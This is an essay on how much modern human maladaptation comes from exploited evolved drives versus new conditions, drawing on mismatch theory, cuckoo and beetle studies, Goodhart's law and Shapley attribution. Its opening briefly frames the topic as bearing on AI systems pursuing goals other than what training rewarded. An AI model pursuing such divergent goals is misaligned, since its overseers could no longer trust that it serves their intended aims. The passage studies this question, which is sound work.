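# How much of modern human maladaptation comes from exploitation and how much from novelty

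## Evolved drives as proxies, and two ways they fail

An evolved drive is a motivation, such as appetite or sexual desire, that natural selection produced because acting on it used to aid reproduction. Several modern troubles look like such drives going wrong. People in rich countries eat until it damages their health, have too few children to replace themselves, and lose hours a day to their phones. Evolutionary accounts of these troubles often conflate two causes, exploitation and novelty. Exploitation occurs when, for example, a food company changes a recipe because the change makes people eat more. Novelty occurs when a new condition, such as plentiful food or cheap contraception, makes a drive go wrong without anyone trying to exploit it.

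The relative shares of exploitation and novelty matter for the argument that AI systems may end up pursuing something other than what their training rewarded, just as evolution trained humans to spread their genes and humans ended up pursuing other things. How well this analogy holds depends partly on whether the human drives failed because conditions changed or because someone exploited them.

### Why selection builds drives that follow proxies

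Natural selection preserves a heritable design when organisms that carry it leave more copies of it, through their own offspring or through relatives who share it. Biologists call success by this measure inclusive genetic fitness. Selection did not produce animals that want this success, in large part because animals cannot detect it. The reproductive effect of eating one fruit rather than another appears years later, if at all, mixed with the effects of thousands of other acts. But an animal tastes sweetness immediately. Where human ancestors foraged, sweet things were mostly fruit, yams and honey, so an ancestor who liked sweetness ate well without knowing anything about sugar or genes. Sweetness was a proxy, something easy to detect or pursue that stands in for what selection favoured.

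Selection also proceeds by small modifications, each of which has to be useful when it appears. A mutation that makes sweet food slightly more pleasant can help its first carrier. A mutation that created a desire to spread genes would help only a creature that already understood heredity and could work out what that desire required at each meal. Even that creature would probably do better with an appetite, because appetite is faster than reasoning.

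A proxy only has to be right often enough, in the conditions where selection is acting, that following it brings more benefit than cost on average. It may be unreliable in other conditions.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, built a general account of behaviour on this point. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they argue that present conditions cannot explain an organism's design, because selection had already produced it. The organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits", and present conditions serve only as inputs to those programs. If the resulting behaviour is still adaptive, that is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways the programs depend on. They later summarised the idea in a line quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, which says that individual organisms are "adaptation-executers" and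 not "fitness-maximizers".

Appetite shows the difference between the two descriptions. The LessWrong Wiki points out that if taste buds maximised fitness, people whose diet held too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, but nobody has observed this. Sexual desire can also be satisfied without increasing fitness. It is mostly a desire for sex and for a particular partner, and a couple who use contraception can have both without the children that once tended to follow.

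Tooby and Cosmides give a less obvious sexual example, a mechanism that seems to dampen people's sexual interest in anyone with whom they spent their first years in close contact. Among hunter-gatherers those people were usually siblings, so early closeness was a good proxy for kinship, and the mechanism prevented inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim then raised unrelated children together in small nursery groups, and the children grew up with little sexual interest in one another, although they were suitable mates. The founders wanted communal childcare and did not intend this effect. Tooby and Cosmides call a change in rearing conditions like this an environmental "mutation", and a single one can be enough to make behaviour maladaptive.

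In 1990, Tooby and Cosmides were writing against a school of evolutionary biologists who explained behaviour by its present contribution to fitness. A researcher of that school would explain the kibbutz case by looking for some advantage in avoiding one's nursery-mates as partners, such as strangers being easier to deceive. Tooby and Cosmides object that a determined researcher can always find such an advantage by adding constraints to the explanation. They accept fitness maximisation as a thought experiment, but not as a description of what organisms do. The kibbutz case depends on the incest-avoidance mechanism being real, and they call it only "putatively" typical of the species. But the broader claim hardly depends on this case, since many people use contraception and enjoy cheeseburgers.

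### Mismatch and supernormal stimuli

Biologists and psychologists call the kibbutz result an evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait works badly because the environment has changed faster than the trait could evolve. Tooby and Cosmides define the environment used for comparison as a statistical composite of the conditions that shaped a given adaptation, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected fitness. It is not a single place or period, such as life on the savannah. Whether something is novel therefore depends on the trait. For example, a communal nursery is new to the mechanism for avoiding incest but doesn't affect milk digestion.

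*The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) sets conditions for calling something a mismatch. An investigator has to say what the mechanism evolved to do, what rule it follows, and what has changed, either in the cues that reach it or in the consequences of what it produces. Unpleasantness alone is not enough, since anxiety, for instance, may be unpleasant even when the mechanism behind it is working properly. The paper uses food as an example. The rule "prefer and eat the sweetest-tasting things" led foragers to fruit and honey, but in a supermarket the same rule leads to soda and candy. With contraception, the consequence changes instead, since the cues for desire can stay exactly the same while sex no longer leads to pregnancy.

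Candy also illustrates a supernormal stimulus, one that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural stimulus does. The idea comes from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen's work with herring gulls. A gull chick begs for food by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip, and the parent responds by bringing up food. In experiments that Tinbergen published with Albert Perdeck in 1950, chicks pecked faster at a thin red rod with three white bands near its end than at an accurate three-dimensional copy of a parent's head, although the rod looks very little like a gull. The chicks were responding to a few features, including redness, thinness and sharp contrast, rather than recognizing a parent, and a rod can be redder, thinner and more sharply contrasting than a real bill.

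The rod is a better example than the common textbook one, in which Tinbergen varied the colour of the patch on a model bill and chicks supposedly favoured red. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) re-examined the 1948 report in *Tinbergen revisited* and found that the chicks had pecked more at a black patch than a red one. Tinbergen later attributed this result to an error of method.

A supernormal stimulus is defined by its effect on the animal, whatever its origin. Tinbergen made the rod to see what chicks would do. Outside the laboratory, such stimuli can arise in at least two other ways.

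### Bottles and cuckoos

Males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, a glossy golden-brown insect about four centimetres long, fly a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are large and cannot fly. In September 1981, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found males in Dongara, Western Australia, trying to mate with squat beer bottles known as stubbies. They then set four bottles side by side on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), their report also describes a male that held on to his bottle while ants bit his exposed genitals.

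Four bottles in a row can show attraction and persistence, but not that a male would choose a stubbie over a real female, so the word "supernormal" goes slightly beyond this trial. A photo caption in Van Den Berg (2021), *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, goes further and applies the word to the beetles' drive. The drive itself was normal. It led males to large, brown, shiny things, which worked as long as females were the only such things around.

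Williams (2011) says in *Nature mimics* that the industry produced the resemblance "unintentionally". The bottle's appeal to beetles was a by-product, a feature that triggers a drive but was there for another reason. The brewers would have gone on selling the same bottle even if every beetle in Western Australia had ignored it.

A common cuckoo lays a single egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the warbler's eggs or young out of the nest, and the foster parents then feed it as often as they would feed a brood of four. In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble at Cambridge worked out how one chick gets fed this often. To test whether size was the reason, they replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a young cuckoo. The parents fed it only as often as they would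 feed one warbler chick. The cuckoo's advantage was its calls. A lone warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a blackbird or thrush chick about once, a whole warbler brood about 3.6 times, and a cuckoo chick 5.6 times. When the researchers played recorded cuckoo calls beside a blackbird chick, the parents brought enough food for an entire brood, Times Higher Education reported that June.

The blackbird chick was equally foreign to the nest whether the loudspeaker was on or off, so the call must have caused the hosts to bring extra food. Unlike the bottle, the call evolved its form because of its effect on the animal it deceives. Cuckoo chicks whose calls drew more food were more likely to survive and breed, so the hosts' responses steered the evolution of the call. An exploiter, as the term is used here, is a person, firm or selection process that adjusts a stimulus because the adjustment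 makes an evolved drive respond more. Selection on cuckoos fits this definition even though no cuckoo planned the call.

The warblers' rule, roughly "bring more food when there is more calling", is reasonable. A chick that exaggerates its hunger takes food from siblings that share its genes, which helps to keep begging in line with need. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* that this constraint barely applies to a cuckoo, because it has no kin among the host's young.

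By the time common cuckoo hosts are feeding a young cuckoo, their own chicks are usually dead. The popular claim that host parents prefer the cuckoo to their own chicks, which Li and colleagues repeat in their table of mismatches, therefore cannot be quite right for this species. It comes closer for the great spotted cuckoo, which grows up alongside the chicks of its magpie hosts, because those chicks rarely survive to leave the nest. Yet *An experimental test of host’s life history traits modulation* attributes their deaths to the cuckoo's earlier hatching and faster growth, which is not the same as favouritism. The bias can reverse once the birds have left the nest. *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* notes that magpie parents put young cuckoos at a disadvantage if they reared them together with magpie chicks.

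The common cuckoo's call also doesn't work on every bird. Tian and colleagues played it at the nests of barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos mostly use another host, the Oriental reed warbler. They expected the swallows to bring more food. Male swallows fed their chicks less often during cuckoo calls than during silence or recordings of swallow chicks, and females did the same when the recorded cuckoos came from reed warbler nests. The silent session always came first, and the cuckoo recordings were a little quieter than the swallow ones, but neither flaw affects both comparisons. Tian and colleagues conclude that the call is suited to the cuckoo's regular hosts and does not increase parental care in all birds. We would expect this if the responses of particular hosts shaped the call. But the call can't be very specific to those hosts, because they also cite an experiment in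 which cuckoo calls raised feeding by red-winged blackbirds, a North American species that common cuckoos hardly ever meet.

### The human question

For obesity, low fertility and compulsive media use, the question is how much is due to novelty, as with the beetles and the bottle, and how much to exploitation, as with the warblers and the cuckoo. The beetles show that a drive can fail badly without an exploiter, and the warblers show that an exploiter can make one fail, but most human cases are mixtures, and the proportions can't be inferred from either example. An essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences describes human taste buds as operating in a world of "cheap chocolate and constant bombardment by advertisements". Chocolate is cheap largely because it is abundant, and cheap chocolate would tempt people even without advertising, but companies advertise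 because it works. Both influences act on the same person eating the same bar, and the eating looks the same whichever did more. The strength of the temptation doesn't distinguish them either, since a beetle will cling to a bottle that nobody designed for it while ants eat him. It would help to compare the world as it is with one in which chocolate is just as cheap but nobody has tuned the recipe or the advertising to make people want more.

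## Deciding what counts as a failure and who counts as an exploiter

A woman who uses contraception for thirty years and never has a child has failed by the standard of natural selection. But she may be in excellent health, and if she never wanted children, she may have succeeded by her own standard. A man who drinks soda all day and develops diabetes at fifty-five, after raising four children, has succeeded by the standard of natural selection, but his health has suffered. Whether he has failed by his own standard depends on what he thinks of the soda when he considers it calmly.

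### Three yardsticks

A claim that a drive has "failed" is incomplete without a standard, which could be fitness, health or a person's considered wishes. Li and colleagues distinguish a mismatch's effect on fitness from its effect on the individual. Their examples are birth control, which lowers fitness but is desirable for people who do not want children, and nepotism in a business, which can help a family's genes and still be undesirable.

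They list heavy consumption of processed sugar as bad on both counts. But its effect on fitness may be small, because type 2 diabetes and heart disease mostly appear after people have had their children. Obesity can reduce fertility, so the effect is probably not zero. Still, a diet could badly damage people's health without much changing how many descendants they have.

Philosophers disagree about whether harm belongs in the definition of mismatch. Elisabeth Lloyd and her co-authors count only detrimental consequences as mismatch. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, objects that new conditions can also be good for an organism. He defines mismatch as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effects for which selection favoured it, or makes it worse at producing them. For example, mice may have mechanisms for escaping cats that do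 nothing in a place without cats, but such a place is good for mice. This neutral definition suits the present question better because an investigator can first establish that a drive has stopped producing the effects it was selected for, and then ask, on each yardstick, whether anyone is worse off.

The most disputed test of failure is whether a behavior goes against a person's considered wishes. Economists distinguish the preferences people reveal by their choices from the ones they would endorse on reflection. In 1988, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that an addict shows a preference for drugs by taking them. John, Caldwell and colleagues point out in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024) that this approach rules out the failure by assumption. Someone who agrees with Becker and Murphy can still say that a habit damages health or fitness, but cannot call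 an evening of scrolling a failure merely because the person regrets it the next day.

Obesity is usually considered a failure because it harms health, low fertility because it reduces fitness (at least in evolutionary discussions), and compulsive media use because it conflicts with what people want for themselves. A share calculated by one of these standards does not carry over to another. If tuned recipes caused half of someone's excess weight, they did not necessarily cause half of any reduction in how many descendants that person has.

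### A hijacked drive need not have an exploiter

Li and colleagues sort mismatches by type and by whether their source is natural or human. A mismatch is "forced" when a new environment imposes itself on the organism, and "hijacked" when a drive favours a new stimulus over the kind it evolved to process. Their example of a forced, natural mismatch is the environmental change behind the late Permian mass extinctions. *Nudging evolutionary mismatched behaviors* (Van Vugt, De Vries and Li, 2020) gives a milder natural case, the lack of sunlight in Nordic climates, which can leave people short of vitamin D and prone to seasonal depression. Li and colleagues' example of a forced, human-made mismatch is the eye that receives too few of the stimuli it needs to develop properly, as may happen in children who spend their days on books and screens. Hijacked mismatches include the preference for candy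 over fruit, which has a human source, and the cuckoo chick's call, which has a natural one.

The definition of "hijacked" mentions only a preference, so a drive can be hijacked without a hijacker. If a male jewel beetle prefers a beer bottle to a female, the bottle has hijacked his drive, although the brewers had no interest in beetles. Knowing whether a stimulus is man-made or natural does not identify an exploiter either. The man-made bottle has no exploiter, but the cuckoo's natural call does, namely selection on cuckoos. Even a forced mismatch can involve an exploiter. For example, a casino might shut out daylight because people then gamble for longer, although its customers have not chosen darkness over daylight.

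Other writers use "hijacked" more loosely. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, write that companies mass-producing unhealthy food now hijack the preference for sweetness. A passage by Yudkowsky in the LessWrong Wiki's *Superstimulus* mixes novelty with exploitation. It describes the candy bar as a point in the space of tastes "that wasn't in the training dataset", which is about novelty, and then describes tastiness as "reverse-engineered", which is about exploitation. Something can be new to human taste buds without anyone having reverse-engineered them.

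Yong and colleagues also divide mismatches by what has gone wrong with the mechanism:

- The intensity of a cue may change. It can rise, as with the beetles' bottles, or fall, as when frogs in urban wetlands hear a thinner chorus of other frogs and breed less.
- Something else may replace the old input, as when street lamps replace the moon and nocturnal moths gather around them.
- The mechanism may receive its normal input and behave normally, but with bad results, as when migrating thrushes fly into glass.

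Candy belongs to the first form and contraception to the third. None of these animal examples has an exploiter, but an exploiter could use the same mechanisms. An entomologist who hangs up a bright lamp to collect moths uses the same response that a street lamp triggers. We could not tell from the moths' behaviour which lamp someone had chosen for its effect on them.

The standard evidence for mismatch has the same limitation. Van Vugt and colleagues say that blaming obesity on mismatch requires showing that people prefer processed food to fruit, that this preference causes health problems, and that these problems are much rarer among hunter-gatherers. That is a sensible requirement, but hunter-gatherers lack both supermarkets and food companies. They differ from people in rich countries in both the abundance of their food and whether companies tune it, so a large difference in health problems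 would fit either cause.

### How closely the feature follows the drive

Whether a feature counts as exploitation depends on how it got its present form. The processes that can shape a feature fall on a rough scale from no optimization to deliberate design. People's own search for new satisfactions needs a separate class.

| What shaped the feature | Examples | Would a different drive have led to a different feature? | Where a resulting failure belongs |
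|---|---|---|---|
| No optimizer | A dark Nordic winter | No | Novelty |
| An optimizer with another aim | Beer bottles, street lamps, window glass | No | Novelty, as a by-product |
| Blind selection on results | The cuckoo's call, videos that spread because they hold attention | Yes | Exploitation |
| Deliberate design against a known drive | A moth trap, a fake countdown timer in an online shop | Yes | Exploitation |
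| Self-directed search | Artificial sweeteners, contraception | Yes | Novelty, but counted separately |

By-products are easy to mistake for exploitation because someone designed the product, often carefully. Architects choose clear glass so that people can see out, and they would choose it even if birds did not exist. Likewise, a food manufacturer might dry a food to make it keep longer, which also packs more calories into each bite.

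Blind selection can exploit a drive without anyone understanding it. John and colleagues describe social media as a system in which videos and other content compete, and a company promotes them according to clicks and time spent, although the goal might be entertainment. Suppose someone happens to upload a video with a startled face on its cover. If more people click on it, the platform shows it more widely and other uploaders copy it. Startled faces could become common without anyone thinking about why people look at them. John and colleagues argue more generally that rewarding or selecting on a proxy will eventually produce efficient ways to raise it, even if they arise by random variation.

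Most food companies probably combine blind selection with design. Diet Doctor's *The extraordinary science of addictive junk food* quotes a New York Times article in which Geoffrey Bible, a former chief executive of Philip Morris, defends the sugar and salt in his company's foods. If the company gave people less, he says, they would buy less and "the competitor will get our market". The quotation is second-hand and Bible has an interest in the matter, but if he is right, competition would preserve a recipe that appeals to people's appetites even if every executive disliked it.

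At the deliberate end, John and colleagues cite "dark patterns", digital interfaces designed to raise profits by deceiving or manipulating users. Only some of these are exploitation in the sense used here. A fake countdown timer may work by triggering a fear of losing something scarce, which could well be an evolved response, but a cancellation button hidden three menus deep works mostly because people give up. Advertising is also mixed. Some economists hold that it chiefly informs people, others that it can change what they want. An advertisement listing where chocolate is cheapest can inform people without making chocolate more tempting, while a close-up of melting chocolate seems to give them little information.

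Self-directed search is different because the person doing the optimizing is also the one who has the drive. John and colleagues use the example of aspartame, which binds to the tongue's sweetness receptors and tastes about 200 times as sweet as ordinary sugar. The receptor is now failing as a guide to calories, but people choose aspartame because they want the taste without the calories. Contraception similarly lets people have sex without pregnancy. Companies make and sell both products, so a market can serve a self-directed search as well as exploit a drive. The difference is whether people choose the product because it satisfies a drive without the usual consequence, or whether the seller has added something that makes them want more than they otherwise would.

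### A test, and a dessert

The third column of the table gives a usable test, which is whether the feature would have been different if the drive had been different. If beetles had preferred blue, Australian brewers would still have used brown glass, but if reed warblers had given most food to quiet chicks, selection would have favoured quiet cuckoos. The test is based on how biologists identify functions. Cofnas, following the philosopher Karen Neander, takes a trait's function to be the effect that helped cause its selection. Similarly, a feature counts as exploitation only if its effect on the drive helped bring the feature about.

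The test works only for a particular feature and a fairly small change in the drive. If people had no liking for sweetness, there would be no candy industry, so every feature of every candy bar would pass the test. It is more informative to ask whether a slightly weaker sweet tooth would have led the maker to use slightly less sugar. The answer can also be partial. Jam-makers would still need a good deal of sugar as a preservative if their customers cared less for sweetness, so only the sugar beyond that amount is there for its taste.

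It sometimes helps to find a consumer with a different drive. Cats cannot taste sweetness, so a manufacturer who puts sugar in cat food must have another reason, such as making it browner. This comparison is harder to make for human food, but internal documents or records of product trials may show what the maker was trying to achieve. Blind selection may involve no intention, so the investigator has to look at which versions survived and why.

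Baklava is a harder case. Cooks have refined it over many generations, keeping the versions people liked. Some of its features have other explanations, since syrup helps it keep and small diamonds are easy to serve. But if people had a weaker taste for sugar and fat, cooks would surely have settled on a less sweet, less buttery pastry. Its richness therefore passes the test, and the process that produced it is an exploiter by the definition used here, although the process was partly self-directed, because cooks ate their own baklava.

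The definition can count even somebody's grandmother as an exploiter, because it doesn't require the ill will or unfairness that the ordinary word implies. Tinbergen was an exploiter when he made the red rod for his gull chicks, and so is a school cook who gets children to eat more carrots by roasting them. An exploitation-driven failure requires both a tuned stimulus and a failure on some yardstick, and it includes only the part of the failure that would disappear without the tuning.

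For most of its history baklava probably caused little failure of any kind, because butter, nuts and sugar were expensive and people ate it mainly on special occasions. Now suppose someone eats it every day because a supermarket sells it cheaply. The price has changed and the recipe is no more tempting than before, but the recipe's past refinement may still contribute to the failure. How much it contributes depends on what this person would do with plain cake at the same price. If they would eat nearly as much of it, novelty accounts for most of the failure. If they wouldn't eat it at all, the long refinement of the baklava recipe matters a great deal, even though it happened centuries ago.

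### Goodhart's law

In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for dead ones, and later for their tails. According to John and colleagues, residents handed in thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to run through the city, and some people bred rats for the reward. Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. In the law's popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

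In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide such failures into four types. They imagine a regulator who has a goal, G, but can only select by a proxy, M. For food, the regulator is a person's appetite, M is how good a food tastes, and G is how much it helps the person's fitness.

**Regressional** failure occurs whenever the proxy is imperfect. In the simplest model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise. Choosing the option with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for noise, so the tastiest food will usually be less valuable than its taste suggests. Foragers faced this problem too, and it requires neither new conditions nor an exploiter.

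**Extremal** failure occurs when selecting for a proxy pushes it into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the goal G equals M + x while the proxy M is at or below a threshold a, and M + y above it. If M is the amount of sweet food a person eats in a day, a might be roughly what a lucky forager could find, and y would be a large negative number.

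**Causal** failure occurs when an intervention breaks the connection between proxy and goal. A teacher who edits pupils' test scores makes the scores useless as a measure of learning.

**Adversarial** failure occurs when another agent, with goals of its own, causes the collapse. In one model, the regulator's proxy is M = G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is anything that raises the proxy without serving that goal. The other agent selects for its own goal multiplied by X. A food company whose goal is profit would therefore favour products that are both profitable and high in X, which could be flavourings that make food delicious without making it more nourishing. When people later choose by taste, they pick the company's profitable products.

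Extremal failure corresponds roughly to novelty and adversarial failure to exploitation. The match is loose, partly because a single failure can be both, since *extremal* describes where the proxy breaks down and *adversarial* describes who took it there. A candy bar with a carefully tuned recipe can fit both descriptions. Manheim and Garrabrant say that an adversary can work by creating extremal failures, worsening regressional ones or intervening causally. A critical post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, similarly objects that an earlier version of the scheme defines the adversarial type in terms of agents and the others in terms of statistics. Its author came to accept this, but it matters here because adding up extremal and adversarial failures would count the tuned candy bar twice.

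Novelty also covers cases that extremal failure does not. The Nordic winter harms people without anybody selecting for a proxy, so it is not a Goodhart effect. Contraception fits the causal type better than the extremal one, since couples who use it need not have more sex than usual. Manheim and Garrabrant call one kind of causal failure "intermediary intervention", in which someone fixes the value of a variable on the chain between goal and metric, making the two independent. Contraception does something similar by preventing conception, which lies between sex and children. The fit is imperfect because their chain runs from the goal to the metric, whereas sex, the metric, comes before children, the goal.

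Their adversary also knows which metric the regulator uses, whereas a cuckoo knows nothing about warblers' feeding rules and a video can't know what holds attention. John and colleagues avoid this difficulty by counting passive selection on a proxy as enough, even without intention. Exploitation as defined here therefore includes blind selection, which makes it broader than adversarial failure in the strict sense.

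Pursuing a measure can end in disaster even when no adversary is involved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model without an adversary, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If ξ follows a normal distribution, pursuing M does little harm. If ξ instead has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large discrepancies are much more common, and M and G become negatively correlated among the highest values of M, where a better score tends to mean a worse result. The severity of a failure therefore depends on which extreme options exist, and does not by itself show that anyone put them there on purpose.

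### Whether the two causes can be separated

A sceptic could accept all these definitions and still doubt that they separate exploitation from novelty in practice. Markets produce most of the novelty in modern life because people want things. Yong and Kanazawa (2025), in *Why evolutionary mismatches are ubiquitous while evolutionary matches are rare*, argue that technologies meant to meet human needs lead to oversupply and to stimulation that is too strong or too weak, and that people then invent further remedies in a cycle that never ends. On this view, it is hard to imagine a world with the novelty but without the exploitation. The responsiveness test seems to make matters worse, because abundance itself passes it. Planters, for example, would have grown less sugar cane if people had cared less for sweetness.

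Satisfying a drive differs from making it respond more strongly, and only the second counts as exploitation under the definition used here. A confectioner who adjusts a recipe until people cannot stop eating is therefore an exploiter, while a farmer who plants more cane because people want sugar is not. The line is not always clear. A shop that puts sweets beside the till makes them easier to reach, but also puts them in front of people who were not thinking about sweets. If the shop chose the spot because seeing sweets makes customers want some, the placement is exploitation even though the sweets are unchanged.

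The more practical reply is that experimenters can separate the causes without imagining a different economy. They can compare tuned and untuned versions of an existing product, keeping price and availability the same. The Cambridge experiment on reed warblers used this design, keeping a blackbird chick in the nest whether or not cuckoo calls were playing. Similarly, a trial could use a commercial chocolate bar in both arms, with only one arm getting the recipe that the maker chose for its effect on appetite.

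This comparison measures what the tuning adds once the product exists, but not how far human drives led to cheap chocolate existing at all. Anyone who counts abundance as novelty leaves out that earlier history. The result may also depend on the trial's conditions. An irresistible recipe might make little difference to people who can afford one bar a month and a large difference to people who pass a well-stocked shop every day, in which case part of the harm requires both the recipe and the shop.

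## Turning counterfactuals into shares

Suppose that 100 people in an invented town are obese. Sweets are newly cheap and plentiful there, and a confectioner has tuned the recipe so that customers eat more. Finding how many of the 100 cases come from the tuning requires comparing the town with imaginary versions of itself that lack the tuning, the cheap sweets or both.

Let Y(n,e) be the size of the failure, which here is the number of cases. The letter n is 1 if the novel condition is present and 0 if it is absent, and e is 1 or 0 in the same way for the exploiter. The invented numbers are:

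| | No exploiter (e = 0) | Exploiter (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Old conditions (n = 0) | Y(0,0) = 0 | Y(0,1) = 0 |
| New conditions (n = 1) | Y(1,0) = 40 | Y(1,1) = 100 |

Y(0,1) is zero because a tempting recipe harms nobody in this town when sweets are too expensive to eat often, as baklava was for most of its history.

Novelty alone produces Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = 40 cases, which is the novelty-driven failure. The exploiter adds Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) = 60, which is the exploitation-driven failure. The total is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 100. The two parts always add up to the total because Y(1,0) cancels out.

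Removing the confectioner would therefore remove 60 per cent of the cases. Removing the cheap sweets but leaving the confectioner in business would take the town from Y(1,1) to Y(0,1) and remove 100 per cent. The two shares add up to 160 per cent because sixty people are obese only because the sweets are both cheap and tuned. Removing either cause would prevent these cases, so the sum counts them twice. Statisticians call this overlap an interaction and calculate it as Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0), which is 60 here.

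### Splitting the interaction

The same difficulty comes up when people share the credit for something good. Sempere (2019) discusses it in *Shapley values* for effective altruists, who try to estimate how much good their donations and projects do. They usually measure an agent's impact as the value of the world with the agent minus its value without the agent. This removal calculation goes wrong in similar ways when several agents contribute to one result. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result.

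A cause's Shapley value is the average number of cases it adds when the causes are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. In the town, if novelty comes first, it adds 40 cases and the exploiter then adds 60. If the exploiter comes first, it adds none and novelty then adds 100. The Shapley values are therefore 70 cases for novelty and 30 for the exploiter.

Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, shows that two methods climate scientists had developed for dividing up a model's response are both the Shapley value. One averages over orders. The other splits each interaction equally among the causes that produce it, which in the town gives novelty its own 40 cases plus half of the 60. The Shapley value is also the only rule that meets four conditions:

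- The shares add up to the total.
- A cause that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Two causes that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
- If an outcome is the sum of two others, such as cases among men and cases among women, each cause's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

These conditions seem fair for dividing a bill, but they don't come from evidence about sweets. Jansma distinguishes decomposition, which lists every separate effect and interaction, from attribution, which compresses that list into one number per cause. The compression loses information. In a second town, cheap sweets alone might cause 70 cases, the recipe alone 30, and the two together 100. The Shapley values would also be 70 and 30, but removing the confectioner there would prevent only 30 cases, half as many as in the first town.

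| Question about the first town | Novelty | Exploiter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many cases would disappear without this cause? | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| How many would this cause produce by itself? | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| How many does each add if novelty comes first? | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| How many does each add if the exploiter comes first? | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| What is each one's average over both orders? | 70 | 30 | 100 |

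All of these figures are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. A health official who can regulate recipes but can't change the price of sugar needs the 60. A historian who wonders what cheap sugar would have done without modern confectioners needs the 40. A court dividing the town's medical costs between a sugar importer and a confectioner could use the Shapley figures, if it thought the four conditions were fair.

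The definitions of novelty-driven and exploitation-driven failure correspond to the row in which novelty comes first. One reason to choose this order is that a confectioner can hardly tune a mass-market product before the mass market exists. But this order attributes the whole interaction to exploitation, so anyone who reports 60 per cent should add that none of those 60 cases would have occurred without the cheap sweets either.

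One cause can also affect another. Cheap sugar makes it profitable to tune recipes, so if sugar became expensive again, the confectioner might close. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020) addresses this problem in research on strokes. Improving people's diets prevents some strokes directly and also lowers blood pressure, so a later blood-pressure treatment prevents fewer. The paper's method simulates each removal together with its effects on the other causes. The paper applies it to ten risk factors, averaging over a random sample of the more than 3.6 million orders in which they can be removed. If removing the cheap sugar also removes the confectioner, the town ends up at Y(0,0) rather than Y(0,1). Both are zero in the example, but they may not be in a real town.

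### Causes that work only together

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the classic account of why the interaction does not naturally belong to either cause. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, he observed, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But when one man only mixes mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks can't tell us how much of the wall each man built. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) concludes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign each one a quantity of the result.

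Lewontin was writing about genes and environments, particularly the psychologist Arthur Jensen's use of statistics on IQ. He criticised analysis of variance, which divides the differences among people into a part that goes with genes, a part that goes with environments, an interaction and a remainder. The sizes of these parts depend on which genes and environments are common in the population. Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The four values of Y(n,e) form a small table of this kind. Lewontin's objection therefore applies to dividing the 60 joint cases between cheap sweets and tuning, but not to the statement that 60 cases would disappear without the tuning.

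Epidemiologists reached a similar view through the idea of a sufficient cause. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines this as a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce a disease, and calls each condition a component cause. In the town, a sweet tooth, cheap sweets and whatever else makes a person susceptible are enough to cause 40 of the cases. The other 60 also need the tuned recipe. The sweet tooth is a component cause of all 100 cases, so 100 per cent of them can be attributed to the evolved drive. *The causal pie model*, an article that applies this model to biology, repeats Rothman's example of the lights in a house, which need a bulb, wiring, a switch, a grid and a power source. The lights go out if any one of these is missing, so the system contains "500% causality".

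Rothman and Greenland illustrate the point with invented rates of head and neck cancer. The rate per 100,000 person-years is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. If people in the last group had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75 per cent of their cases. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 67 per cent. Shapley averaging would give 6 of the 12 cases to smoking and 5 to drinking, and leave 1 that would have occurred without either.

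These rates also show that whether two causes interact can depend on the scale. Together, the two habits produce 6 more cases than the sum of their separate effects. But smoking multiplies the risk by 4, drinking by 3, and the two together by 12, which is 4 × 3, so there is no interaction when the effects are measured as ratios. Counting cases is usually better for deciding what to do, because each case is a person who falls ill, but a large overlap may not be visible in a study that reports only ratios.

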